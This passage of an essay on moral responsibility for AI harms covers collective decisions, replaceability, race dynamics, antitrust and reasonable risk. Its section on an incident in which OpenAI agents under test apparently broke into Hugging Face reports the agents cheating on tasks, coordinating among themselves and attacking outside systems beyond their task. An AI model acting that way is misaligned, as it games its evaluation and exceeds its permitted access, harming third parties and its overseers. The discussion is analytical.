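Another way to rule out voids is to give someone enough power. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible only if, at some point, she could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. They prove that when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no voids if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person can settle the matter either way. In their example, a dean can decide a question or hand it to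 a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member can settle the question alone, but the dean could have, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides. The same would be true of a chief executive who hands a launch decision to a committee.

A company can ensure that someone is responsible for every harmful release without ensuring that someone is responsible for every decision it makes. Naumov and Tao describe the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, under which the president must give the order and two officers must then turn their keys together. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If they are not launched, possibly nobody is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a launch. An AI company could give its chief executive, its head of safety and the chair of its safety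 committee a veto each, so that any of the three could have stopped a harmful release. Sometimes nobody would be responsible for holding back a good product, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

However, Naumov and Tao's test is too strict for judging blame. If three executives all vote for a reckless launch under majority rule, none of them could have stopped it alone, so by that test nobody is responsible for a decision they all wanted. Braham and van Hees's conditions more plausibly make all three responsible, because each could have made herself less likely to be a cause by voting no. The stricter test is more useful for designing a procedure than for judging what people did under it.

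Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of procedures, if there are never any voids and everyone who is responsible answers for exactly the same things, then one person must have complete power over the outcome. A company that wants neither a dictator nor voids has to accept that different people will answer for different parts of a result. In the medicine case, the manager would answer for leaving out the testers' advice, and the directors for never asking about testing. Braham and van Hees prefer this to voids, but they warn that outsiders find such a division hard to understand and that anyone who wants to avoid blame can easily dispute it.

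### Too little blame, or too many people to blame?

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. List treats the disaster as an example of a blame shortfall. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm.

The handbook chapter uses the same disaster to argue the opposite. It finds several people at fault, including the crew member who was asleep when he should have closed the doors, whoever failed to check them, and the ship's designers. In its view, outsiders may be unable to work out how much each person is to blame, but that doesn't mean nobody is. The official inquiry supports this reading. It found that captains had asked for a light to show whether the doors were open, and that managers had dismissed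 the idea.

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes a similar view of AI in general. He argues that many people are usually responsible for harm caused by AI, and that the real difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. His argument fits the medicine case well, and it makes it harder for a company to use its own complexity as a defence.

But even when many people are to blame, their combined blame may be too little for the harm done. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses disasters such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which individuals were responsible but, on leading theories, not responsible enough to account for all the harm. Bhargava and Velasquez would reply that harm doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame. The impression that some blame is missing doesn't prove that it is, but it gives investigators a reason to look again at people they may have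 overlooked, such as the managers who refused to put a warning light on the ferry.

In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), the philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda doubts that AI adds a new kind of responsibility gap. The paper argues that the problem turns into either the old problem of many hands or the question of whether groups can be responsible, depending on what kind of agent we take an AI system to be. One way to test this is to imagine a hobbyist who builds and releases an unpredictable agent by herself. If the AI itself created a gap, her case should be as puzzling as a large company's. It is less puzzling because we know whom to ask, and we know to ask whether she had good reason to think the agent was safe.

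So Llorca Albareda seems largely right, although AI makes the problem of many hands worse. "I couldn't have known" is a more believable excuse when the product is hard to understand, and in a large company hundreds of people can offer it.

### Were OpenAI's agents "rogue"?

The same disagreement has become practical since the Hugging Face breach. Many people have called OpenAI's agents "rogue" or "misaligned", meaning that they pursued something other than what their developers intended. Nguyen and colleagues, who have also written a Princeton report on the incident, object that a model's outputs result from human decisions and that there is no evidence that these agents couldn't be controlled. They would treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards. They warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

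Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the UN's scientific panel of presenting corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. This is a little unfair, since the panel has also blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, points out that systems taking this test are supposed to get around restrictions and hack into servers. He thinks the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

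OpenAI lists misalignment as one of the causes, and its evidence is fairly strong. The test had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board, which suggests the agents turned to outside systems when they were stuck. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked *how* they found it, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

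*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a LessWrong post, quotes and disputes the claim by Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, that the model "was doing what it was asked". OpenAI's evidence supports the post. Nobody had asked the agents to break into an unrelated company, and some of them had noted in their reasoning that this was probably outside the task.

But OpenAI's account also supports its critics. The company later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which these agents lacked, could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. It also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. The misalignment therefore came partly from how OpenAI trained the model.

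Both explanations can be true because the breach needed both causes. The missing safeguards would probably have done no harm if the agents had stopped when they couldn't solve a task, and with safeguards in place, the agents' bad habits would probably have led to an alert instead of a break-in. Similarly, we can explain a dog biting a child by the dog's temper and still blame the owner who left the gate open, especially if the owner had rewarded the dog for biting.

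Misalignment would excuse OpenAI's staff only if they had no good reason to expect it. OpenAI itself writes that AI systems have long found ways to cheat, citing a program from a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points. It may have been harder to foresee that agents with separate tasks would organise themselves into a group. That could excuse people for failing to predict the scale of the attack, but not for leaving the monitors off.

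"Rogue" is a worse word than "misaligned" because a rogue employee defies an honest employer, which makes OpenAI sound like a victim. "Misaligned" is accurate if the writer also says who trained the model and who ran it without monitors. Careful readers can avoid being misled by either word. Toh (2026) uses "rogue" in the title of *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* but still asks the government to examine systemic failures.

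Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had caused harm, such as a fake kidnapping and a leaked manuscript. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the person using the system in between 27% and 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure. The experiment didn't test the word "rogue", but it suggests that blame placed on a machine won't automatically return to the company that deployed it.

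*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which a human and an AI both intended harm. Participants saw the human as the bigger cause, even if the human was further from the result. The paper presents this as evidence against a responsibility gap. The finding is evidence that people look for a human to hold responsible, but they could be wrong to do so in a particular case.

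### What people owe when nobody is fully to blame

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would try to comfort the driver by telling him he wasn't to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of what we do, even those that are not our fault.

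Trystan Goetze applies a similar idea to computing. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), he holds that people can be vicariously responsible for an AI system because they are morally entangled with it. Similarly, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but should still go to the neighbour and take responsibility.

So even if an inquiry cleared everyone at the medicine company, the people who built and released the assistant would owe the child's family an honest account of what happened and an apology. The company should also compensate the family, who would otherwise bear all the losses from a product that other people profited from. None of this should replace the search for fault, which Thompson worried often ends when a leader "takes responsibility."

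The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that blame works badly for injustices that arise when huge numbers of people follow ordinary rules, as when shoppers and retailers together keep sweatshops in business. She was more concerned with the duty to change such processes. In her view, everyone who takes part shares that duty, whether or not they are guilty of anything, and how much they should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others.

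Young's account fits the race between AI companies better than it fits a single reckless launch. Executives and large investors have the most power to slow the race. Researchers are privileged and can organise, as a thousand or more did when they signed the open letter in July 2026. An ordinary ChatGPT user has a much smaller duty, perhaps to support sensible regulation. But if an executive has overridden a clear warning, we should start by blaming them, because talk of a shared duty would make their conduct look like everyone's problem.

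In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too easily. She argued that someone who keeps neglecting a duty to help change a dangerous system eventually deserves blame. This seems right, so an honest excuse for the first disaster may not work for the next one.

Companies can also make future voids less likely. List suggests licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if they can show that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. Since the breach, OpenAI has adopted a more modest rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts about a model are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anyone who lets a test continue after that will find it hard to claim that the decision was someone else's.

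## Does it matter that a rival or a replacement would have done the same?

Someone who admits that a decision was theirs can still say that it made no difference. An engineer at the medicine company can say that a colleague would have prepared the release if she had refused, and a director can say that the others would have outvoted him. The chief executive can say that if she had waited six weeks, a rival would have launched first and families would have used its assistant instead.

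Each argument combines two claims that are open to doubt, a prediction that the harm would have happened anyway and a moral claim that people aren't to blame for harm they couldn't have prevented.

### Would the harm really have happened anyway?

The engineer's prediction leaves out the time and skill that a company loses when it replaces someone. Even a three-week delay would have given the medicine company's testers more time. In his reply to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the OpenAI employee leogao wrote that people there apply the same excuse to the whole company, saying that even if OpenAI stopped, some other company would do the work.

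Sometimes a replacement would do more harm. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research much more eagerly. Williams objected to theories that tell George to accept simply because the result would be better. He thought they ignore the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. Carlsmith faced a similar choice when he joined Anthropic. If George takes the job and slows the research down, he can at least defend his choice by pointing to the harm he prevented, but an engineer who works just as fast and carelessly as her replacement would have can't use that defense.

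The chief executive's prediction is about a different product, a rival's assistant, which might have had the same dosing error, a worse one or none. Unless she had some reason to think it was as dangerous as hers, she can't claim that children would have died anyway. Similarly, if OpenAI had released GPT-4o a month later, Google might have gained some customers, but it doesn't follow that Google's chatbot would have done what the Raines say ChatGPT did to their son. The argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face either, because no rival was about to do the same.

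It is reasonable to predict that somebody would have built powerful AI, but predicting that somebody would have caused this particular harm takes separate evidence.

### Five directors and three tests

If a rival or a replacement would have done the same, whether that excuses anyone depends on what counts as contributing to a harm. A vote shows the different views of this most clearly.

The medicine company has five directors, and three votes are enough to approve a launch date that leaves too little time for testing. If they approve it 5–0, no director is pivotal, because the date would still have passed 4–1 if any one of them had voted no. If they approve it 3–2, each of the three who voted yes is pivotal.

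On the pivotal test, a person contributes to an outcome only if a different choice by that person would have changed it. Strangely, this means that one more vote for a reckless decision can clear everyone who voted for it. If a board approves the decision 3–2, the three directors in the majority all count as contributors. If one of the two opponents had also voted yes, the vote would have been 4–1, no single director could have changed the outcome, and none would count as a contributor.

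Lawyers and philosophers developed the NESS test partly to avoid results like this. Under the test, a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", a definition Porter and colleagues also use. Any three yes votes are sufficient to approve the date, and each is necessary to its set because two votes wouldn't be enough. After a 5–0 vote there are ten such sets, and each director's vote belongs to six of them, so all five contributed. Braham and van Hees build their account of responsibility on this test.

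Kutz's participation test depends on what people meant to take part in, so it can include those whose votes did nothing to bring about the decision.

| Test | Yes vote, 5–0 | Yes vote, 3–2 | No vote, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | Did not contribute | Contributed | Did not contribute |
| NESS | Contributed | Contributed | Did not contribute |
| Participation | Contributed | Contributed | Contributed only if she then helped to carry the decision out |

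The engineer's work also counts as a cause under the NESS test, which uses only sets of conditions that actually occurred. Her work belongs to such a set because she prepared the release. The colleague who would have replaced her did nothing, and his willingness to do the work doesn't stop hers from being a cause.

The test identifies who contributed but not how much blame they deserve, which is why Braham and van Hees also require that the person had a reasonable alternative. A director nearly always has one, because he can vote no. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may have much worse options.

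### Parfit on judging acts one at a time

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that one mistake in "moral mathematics" is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. If we judge each shot separately, we have to say that nobody harmed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act harms no one by itself.

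Parfit considered only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Without this limit, we could include anybody, even a passing cyclist, because the man would also have lived if the cyclist and both gunmen had all acted differently. After the 5–0 vote, three directors would have had to change their votes to stop the launch date. Several groups of three could have done this, and each of the five directors belongs to some of them.

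A harder objection is that Parfit's principle seems to ignore what will happen. If a director knows that the other four will vote yes, voting no seems to do no good. Parfit thought that replacements matter when someone decides where to help. In one of his examples, four people can together save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. She should go, because the fifth person will take her place and the miners will live either way.

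So replaceability can be a good reason to spend one's efforts elsewhere, but it doesn't follow that it is a good reason to join in a harm. The rescuer leaves to save ten more lives, while the director who votes yes because he would have lost anyway saves nobody and at most avoids an awkward meeting.

### Small chances of making a large difference

Directors rarely know beforehand how a vote will go. If each of four colleagues is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, there is a 37.5% chance that they will split 2–2 and leave the fifth director with the deciding vote. If each is 90% likely to approve, the chance is still about 5%. At those odds, if the launch would kill 40 people, a no vote would save about two lives on average. A director who learns after a 5–0 vote that his vote didn't decide the outcome can't use that as an excuse for having ignored the chance that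 it would.

Companies can reason about their rivals in the same way. Suppose that AI developers together create a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, and that one company's restraint would lower the chance to 9.5%. The expected number of deaths would fall from 100 to 95. Five expected deaths are a lot to accept for an earlier launch, even though the company could truthfully say that its restraint would almost certainly make no difference to whether the disaster happened.

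Parfit thought it was also a mistake to ignore small chances. He pointed out that engineers who ignored a one-in-a-million risk in each part of a nuclear reactor would soon cause a catastrophe, because the risks add up over many parts, reactors and days.

The numbers can also support the company's excuse. If its restraint let a more careless rival take the lead and raised the chance of disaster to 10.4%, restraint would result in four more expected deaths. The company would need evidence that its restraint would have this effect, because a company that wants to hurry has a motive to believe it.

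Now suppose there are four companies, and that if all of them held back, the chance would fall to 2%. That would save 80 lives in expectation, compared with five if only one company held back. A company that considers only its own choice will overlook most of the lives that could be saved.

### An experiment with mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied how people behave when their own choice is unlikely to change the outcome. Participants could take €10 and let the experimenters kill a healthy mouse, or refuse the money and save it. When each person decided alone about one mouse, about 46% took the money. Other participants chose at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, about 59% took it.

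Refusing did achieve less in a group. If the other seven behaved like people who decided alone, the chance that all of them would refuse was about 1.3%, so one person's refusal saved about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. Some of the participants who took the money may therefore have reasoned quite well about consequences. Yet about 41% refused €10 when refusing would almost certainly save nothing. Many people evidently don't think it is acceptable to take part in something bad just because it will happen anyway.

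Falk and his co-authors also asked participants how likely they thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome, and concluded that these beliefs were a main reason for the difference. They replicated the effect in a second experiment, which replaced the mice with a charity. The effect grew stronger when participants repeated the experiment, which is worrying for organisations whose staff make such decisions regularly.

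In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yağız Özdemir tested the replacement excuse more directly. They found that people did not use it when a social norm condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to be selfish if somebody else could otherwise take the opportunity. Choosing between small payments in a laboratory is very different from making career decisions in AI, but the finding suggests that AI staff would be less tempted by the excuse if their profession clearly regarded skipping a safety test as wrong.

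### What the leaders said in September 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies have described their own situation in similar terms. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach should worry every company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

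*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that over the next nine hours, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the leaders as saying that none of them can slow down alone. This slightly overstates what Amodei wrote. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed on its own to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thought that setting common limits on the rate of progress would require other companies to join, and that a worldwide slowdown would require governments, including China's. He warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over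 Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also write, more carefully, that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. That is true, but it isn't an excuse by itself, because nobody controls what other people do. It excuses a company only if slowing down alone would be useless or harmful. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

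David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, did not accept this. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, observes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and a White House worried about China all discourage them from doing so.

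### Anthropic's six-week delay

Eleven weeks later, Anthropic did slow one part of its work on its own, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

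The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have little effect on the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

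Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that if this rule lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

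Critics were unimpressed by Anthropic's offer to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

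If a six-week delay at one company postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as estimated, the excuse that nobody can slow the race alone is fairly plausible. But Anthropic's main purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal, which it could do without delaying anybody else.

The delay also weakens a different excuse. A company that says competition left no time for safety work has to explain why a rival was able to take six weeks for it. The comparison isn't quite fair to a company that is struggling to keep up, since Anthropic was in a better position to delay than most. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about. But OpenAI was hardly struggling in May 2024 either.

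### Does the race excuse a safety tradeoff?

Competitive pressure would fully excuse a decision only if it left the company with no acceptable choice. We don't blame a cashier for opening the till when a robber threatens to shoot her. A company that delays a launch risks losing money, staff and prestige. These losses are real, but companies accept them for other reasons all the time, and the risk of such losses doesn't usually entitle anyone to endanger other people.

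A more ambitious defence holds that a careful company does good by staying ahead of careless ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his version the "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and rivals copy those practices to compete for them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that this nearly always works once a few have done so. OpenAI's quick promise to admit outside evaluators is some evidence that companies copy one another.

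This defence can justify competing, but it doesn't easily justify a safety shortcut. If a company's reason for staying ahead is that it takes more care than its rivals, it weakens that reason whenever it takes less care to stay ahead. It could still defend an occasional risk as necessary for much greater safety later, but it would have to show that the risk was necessary and that it used its lead as it promised.

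The race reduces blame in some cases. An executive who releases a model after two months of testing, when she wanted three and every rival takes one, is less blameworthy than someone who cuts testing without any competitors. She faces a strong temptation, and she may reasonably fear that waiting longer would achieve nothing. But the race reduces her blame only for the risks it pushed her to take. Using OpenAI's existing monitors on the hacking tests would probably have added little time, so the executives who reportedly put the schedule first would need to explain why monitored tests would have been slower.

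### A duty to seek joint restraint

If a company says it can't safely slow down alone, it has a strong reason to help everyone slow down together. If it doesn't try, it is using as an excuse an obstacle it has done nothing to remove.

What a company should do depends on what kind of race it is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best for itself by hurrying, whatever the others do, so each will be tempted to break an agreement to slow down. In an assurance game, each company would prefer to go slowly if the others did, and hurries only because it doesn't trust them. The leaders' statements in September describe an assurance game. If the leaders were sincere, the companies mainly need proof of what their rivals are doing, and evaluators working inside each company could help provide it. If some companies would still hurry when all the others slowed down, they also need a law with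 penalties.

A company can't convincingly blame the race if it has done none of the things it could do without waiting for its rivals. It can say exactly what it would delay if they did the same, let outsiders check, and support a law that would bind it as well as them. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that it could publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long it takes to check them, which wouldn't require it to slow down.

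People who agree on the duty still disagree about how much restraint to seek. Amodei wants legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each new model. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to reach an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

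### What antitrust law allows

Competition law makes it legally risky for companies to attempt some kinds of joint restraint. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting.

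Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies' alleged agreement to improve products more slowly than competition would require makes subscriptions worth less, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The complaint relies on the leaders' public statements, alleging that they "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats the companies' request for a waiver as a sign that they knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The complaint does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

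The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to limit a product. But a good motive may not protect them if a court finds an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was bad for safety.

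There are good reasons for this strictness. Companies that want to keep prices high or newcomers out can easily claim they are acting for safety, and the public has no vote in a private agreement. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements".

Still, the law lets any company decide on its own to delay a model, as Anthropic did. American courts have also long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an article by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

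Antitrust law is therefore a fair excuse for not signing a secret pact to train models more slowly, but not for opposing a law that would slow every company. It also has nothing to do with whether a company monitors its own tests.

### Can those who started the race plead it?

Several of the companies that now complain about the race helped start it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to produce a rival. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine the following February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made [Google] dance". Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, partly because it feared setting off a race, but has since competed hard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

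Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, a person can't plead duress if he recklessly put himself in a situation where somebody was likely to threaten him. Someone who joins a violent gang, for example, may lose the defence if the gang later orders him to commit a robbery. A company that provoked its rivals into hurrying should similarly get less sympathy when it says those rivals left it no choice.

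This applies more to the people who made those decisions than to, for example, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2026 and had no part in them. Even the founders may have a partial answer, because they could have thought that a race was coming anyway and that they would run it more responsibly than others. But that is the replacement excuse again, and each founder needs evidence that it was true.

It is especially hard for OpenAI to claim that the race took it by surprise. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the final stages of developing human-level AI could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to succeeding first. OpenAI could say that no rival has yet met those conditions, but it would then have to explain which of them Anthropic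 and Google DeepMind fail to meet.

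## How much risk was reasonable, and what did the decision-makers have to know?

A company that can't blame its rivals can still argue that the risk it took was reasonable. Every release carries some risk, so harm from a product doesn't show that anyone did wrong by releasing it. A careful company with hundreds of millions of users will eventually harm one of them, while a reckless one may harm no one for years. Blame depends on whether the risk was too high when the decision-makers took it, and on what they knew or should have known about it.

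### Putting a price on a delay

The best-known test of reasonable risk comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly at fault for its loss because nobody had been on board when it broke loose in New York harbour. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the probability of the barge breaking loose multiplied by the resulting damage. On his test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would cost less than the expected harm it would prevent.

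Suppose an AI company could delay a launch by two weeks at a cost of $50 million, and the product has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that does $2 billion in harm. If the delay would cut that chance to 1%, it would prevent $60 million of expected harm, so the company should wait. If it would cut the chance only to 2%, it would prevent $40 million, and the company may launch without waiting.

The verdict depends on a difference of one percentage point, which nobody can measure well for a product that has never been on sale. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the delay prevents an average of $50 million of harm, which is exactly its cost. An executive who wants to launch will tend to believe the 2% estimate, and a worried tester the 1% estimate, and both may be sincere. The company would do better to get its estimate from somebody who gains nothing from the launch date.

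The $50 million may also overstate the cost of waiting, because it may include sales that would go to a rival during the two weeks. The company would lose that money, but the rival would gain it and customers would still get an assistant, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. If those sales make up $30 million of the total and the rival's product is about as safe, waiting costs society $20 million, and the company should wait under either estimate.

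Hand's test gives clearer answers about cheap precautions. If blocking questions about children's doses would cost $3 million and cut the chance of disaster from 4% to 2.5%, it would prevent $30 million of expected harm. Even if that estimate were nine times too high, the company should still block them. For the same reason, OpenAI's failure to run monitors it already had is harder to excuse than a launch a few weeks too early.

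### The people who carry the risk

Even if every estimate is accurate, the test treats the company's gain and other people's losses as if they belonged to one person. If the delay would prevent only $40 million of harm, the company launches and keeps its $50 million, while strangers bear the $40 million loss without being asked and possibly without getting anything in return.

Adult users accept a company's terms, but they can consent only to risks they know about. The medicine company never told parents about the dosing error. The child who died hadn't consented to any risk, and Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's hacking tests. Some philosophers add that people have a right not to be put in serious danger for someone else's profit, even if that profit is large.

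If everyone at risk had to consent, nobody could drive, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Delaying a product can also harm people. Parents without an AI assistant also get their children's medicine doses wrong, and if a good assistant would prevent one death a week, two more weeks of testing would mean two more deaths. A company that counted only the harm its product might do would ignore those deaths.

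The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a position between these in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept the risk from traffic because they also ride in cars and buy food that came by lorry. A parent could accept a small risk from an assistant that gives better advice than they would otherwise get. It is much harder to say what Hugging Face gained from unmonitored tests that monitored ones could not have provided.

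Whether a company should go by average outcomes depends partly on whose point of view it takes. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, considers this question for machines that decide on people's behalf, such as a robot nurse judging whether a symptom warrants an alarm. Someone facing a single choice can reasonably play safe, even if that gives a slightly worse result on average. But a designer sets the rule for many similar choices, so the rule with the best average will almost certainly produce the best total. Thoma argues that only the average should count from the designer's point of view.

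AI companies naturally see risk from the designer's position, across many cases. Good luck in one case can make up for bad luck in another only when the risks are separate. A hidden flaw in a model that hundreds of millions of people use is more like a single gamble involving all of them, so the company can't rely on a long run of similar cases to even things out.

Hand's test therefore makes most sense as a minimum standard. A company has no good defence for skipping a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would prevent. But a company that passes the test may still have acted wrongly if the people it endangered didn't know about the risk and stood to gain nothing from it.

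Many people would rather companies didn't weigh lives against costs at all. In 1973 Ford estimated that protecting 12.5 million vehicles against fuel leaks in rollovers would cost $137 million and bring benefits of $49.5 million, valuing each death avoided at $200,000. Ford had prepared the analysis for regulators and taken the value of a life from them, but it became notorious as proof that the company had put a price on its customers' lives. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors were inclined to punish companies for doing this kind of analysis, even when they did it properly. This gives executives a perverse incentive not to find out how dangerous their products are.

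### When not knowing is a fault

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know that so much oxygen is dangerous because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. He was wrong not to read it, and Smith asks whether he is also to blame for harming the baby, even though he was trying to help.

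Tracing is the usual way to hold people responsible when they cause harm in ignorance. We trace the harmful act back to an earlier failure to investigate, and blame the person for the act because of that failure. An executive who approves a product without knowing it is dangerous would be to blame if she had wrongly failed to ask about the tests.

In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen uses the same idea to argue that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. The executive's ignorance counts against her only if she was to blame for failing to ask earlier. If she didn't know that she ought to ask, that ignorance must also be traced to an earlier fault, and so on. Rosen thinks the chain can end only where she did something she knew at the time to be wrong, all things considered, and we can rarely tell whether she did.

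This would excuse most complacent executives. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that ignorance can be blameworthy without any such moment. He argued that a person is to blame for her ignorance if we could reasonably have expected her to correct it and she didn't because of faults such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity.

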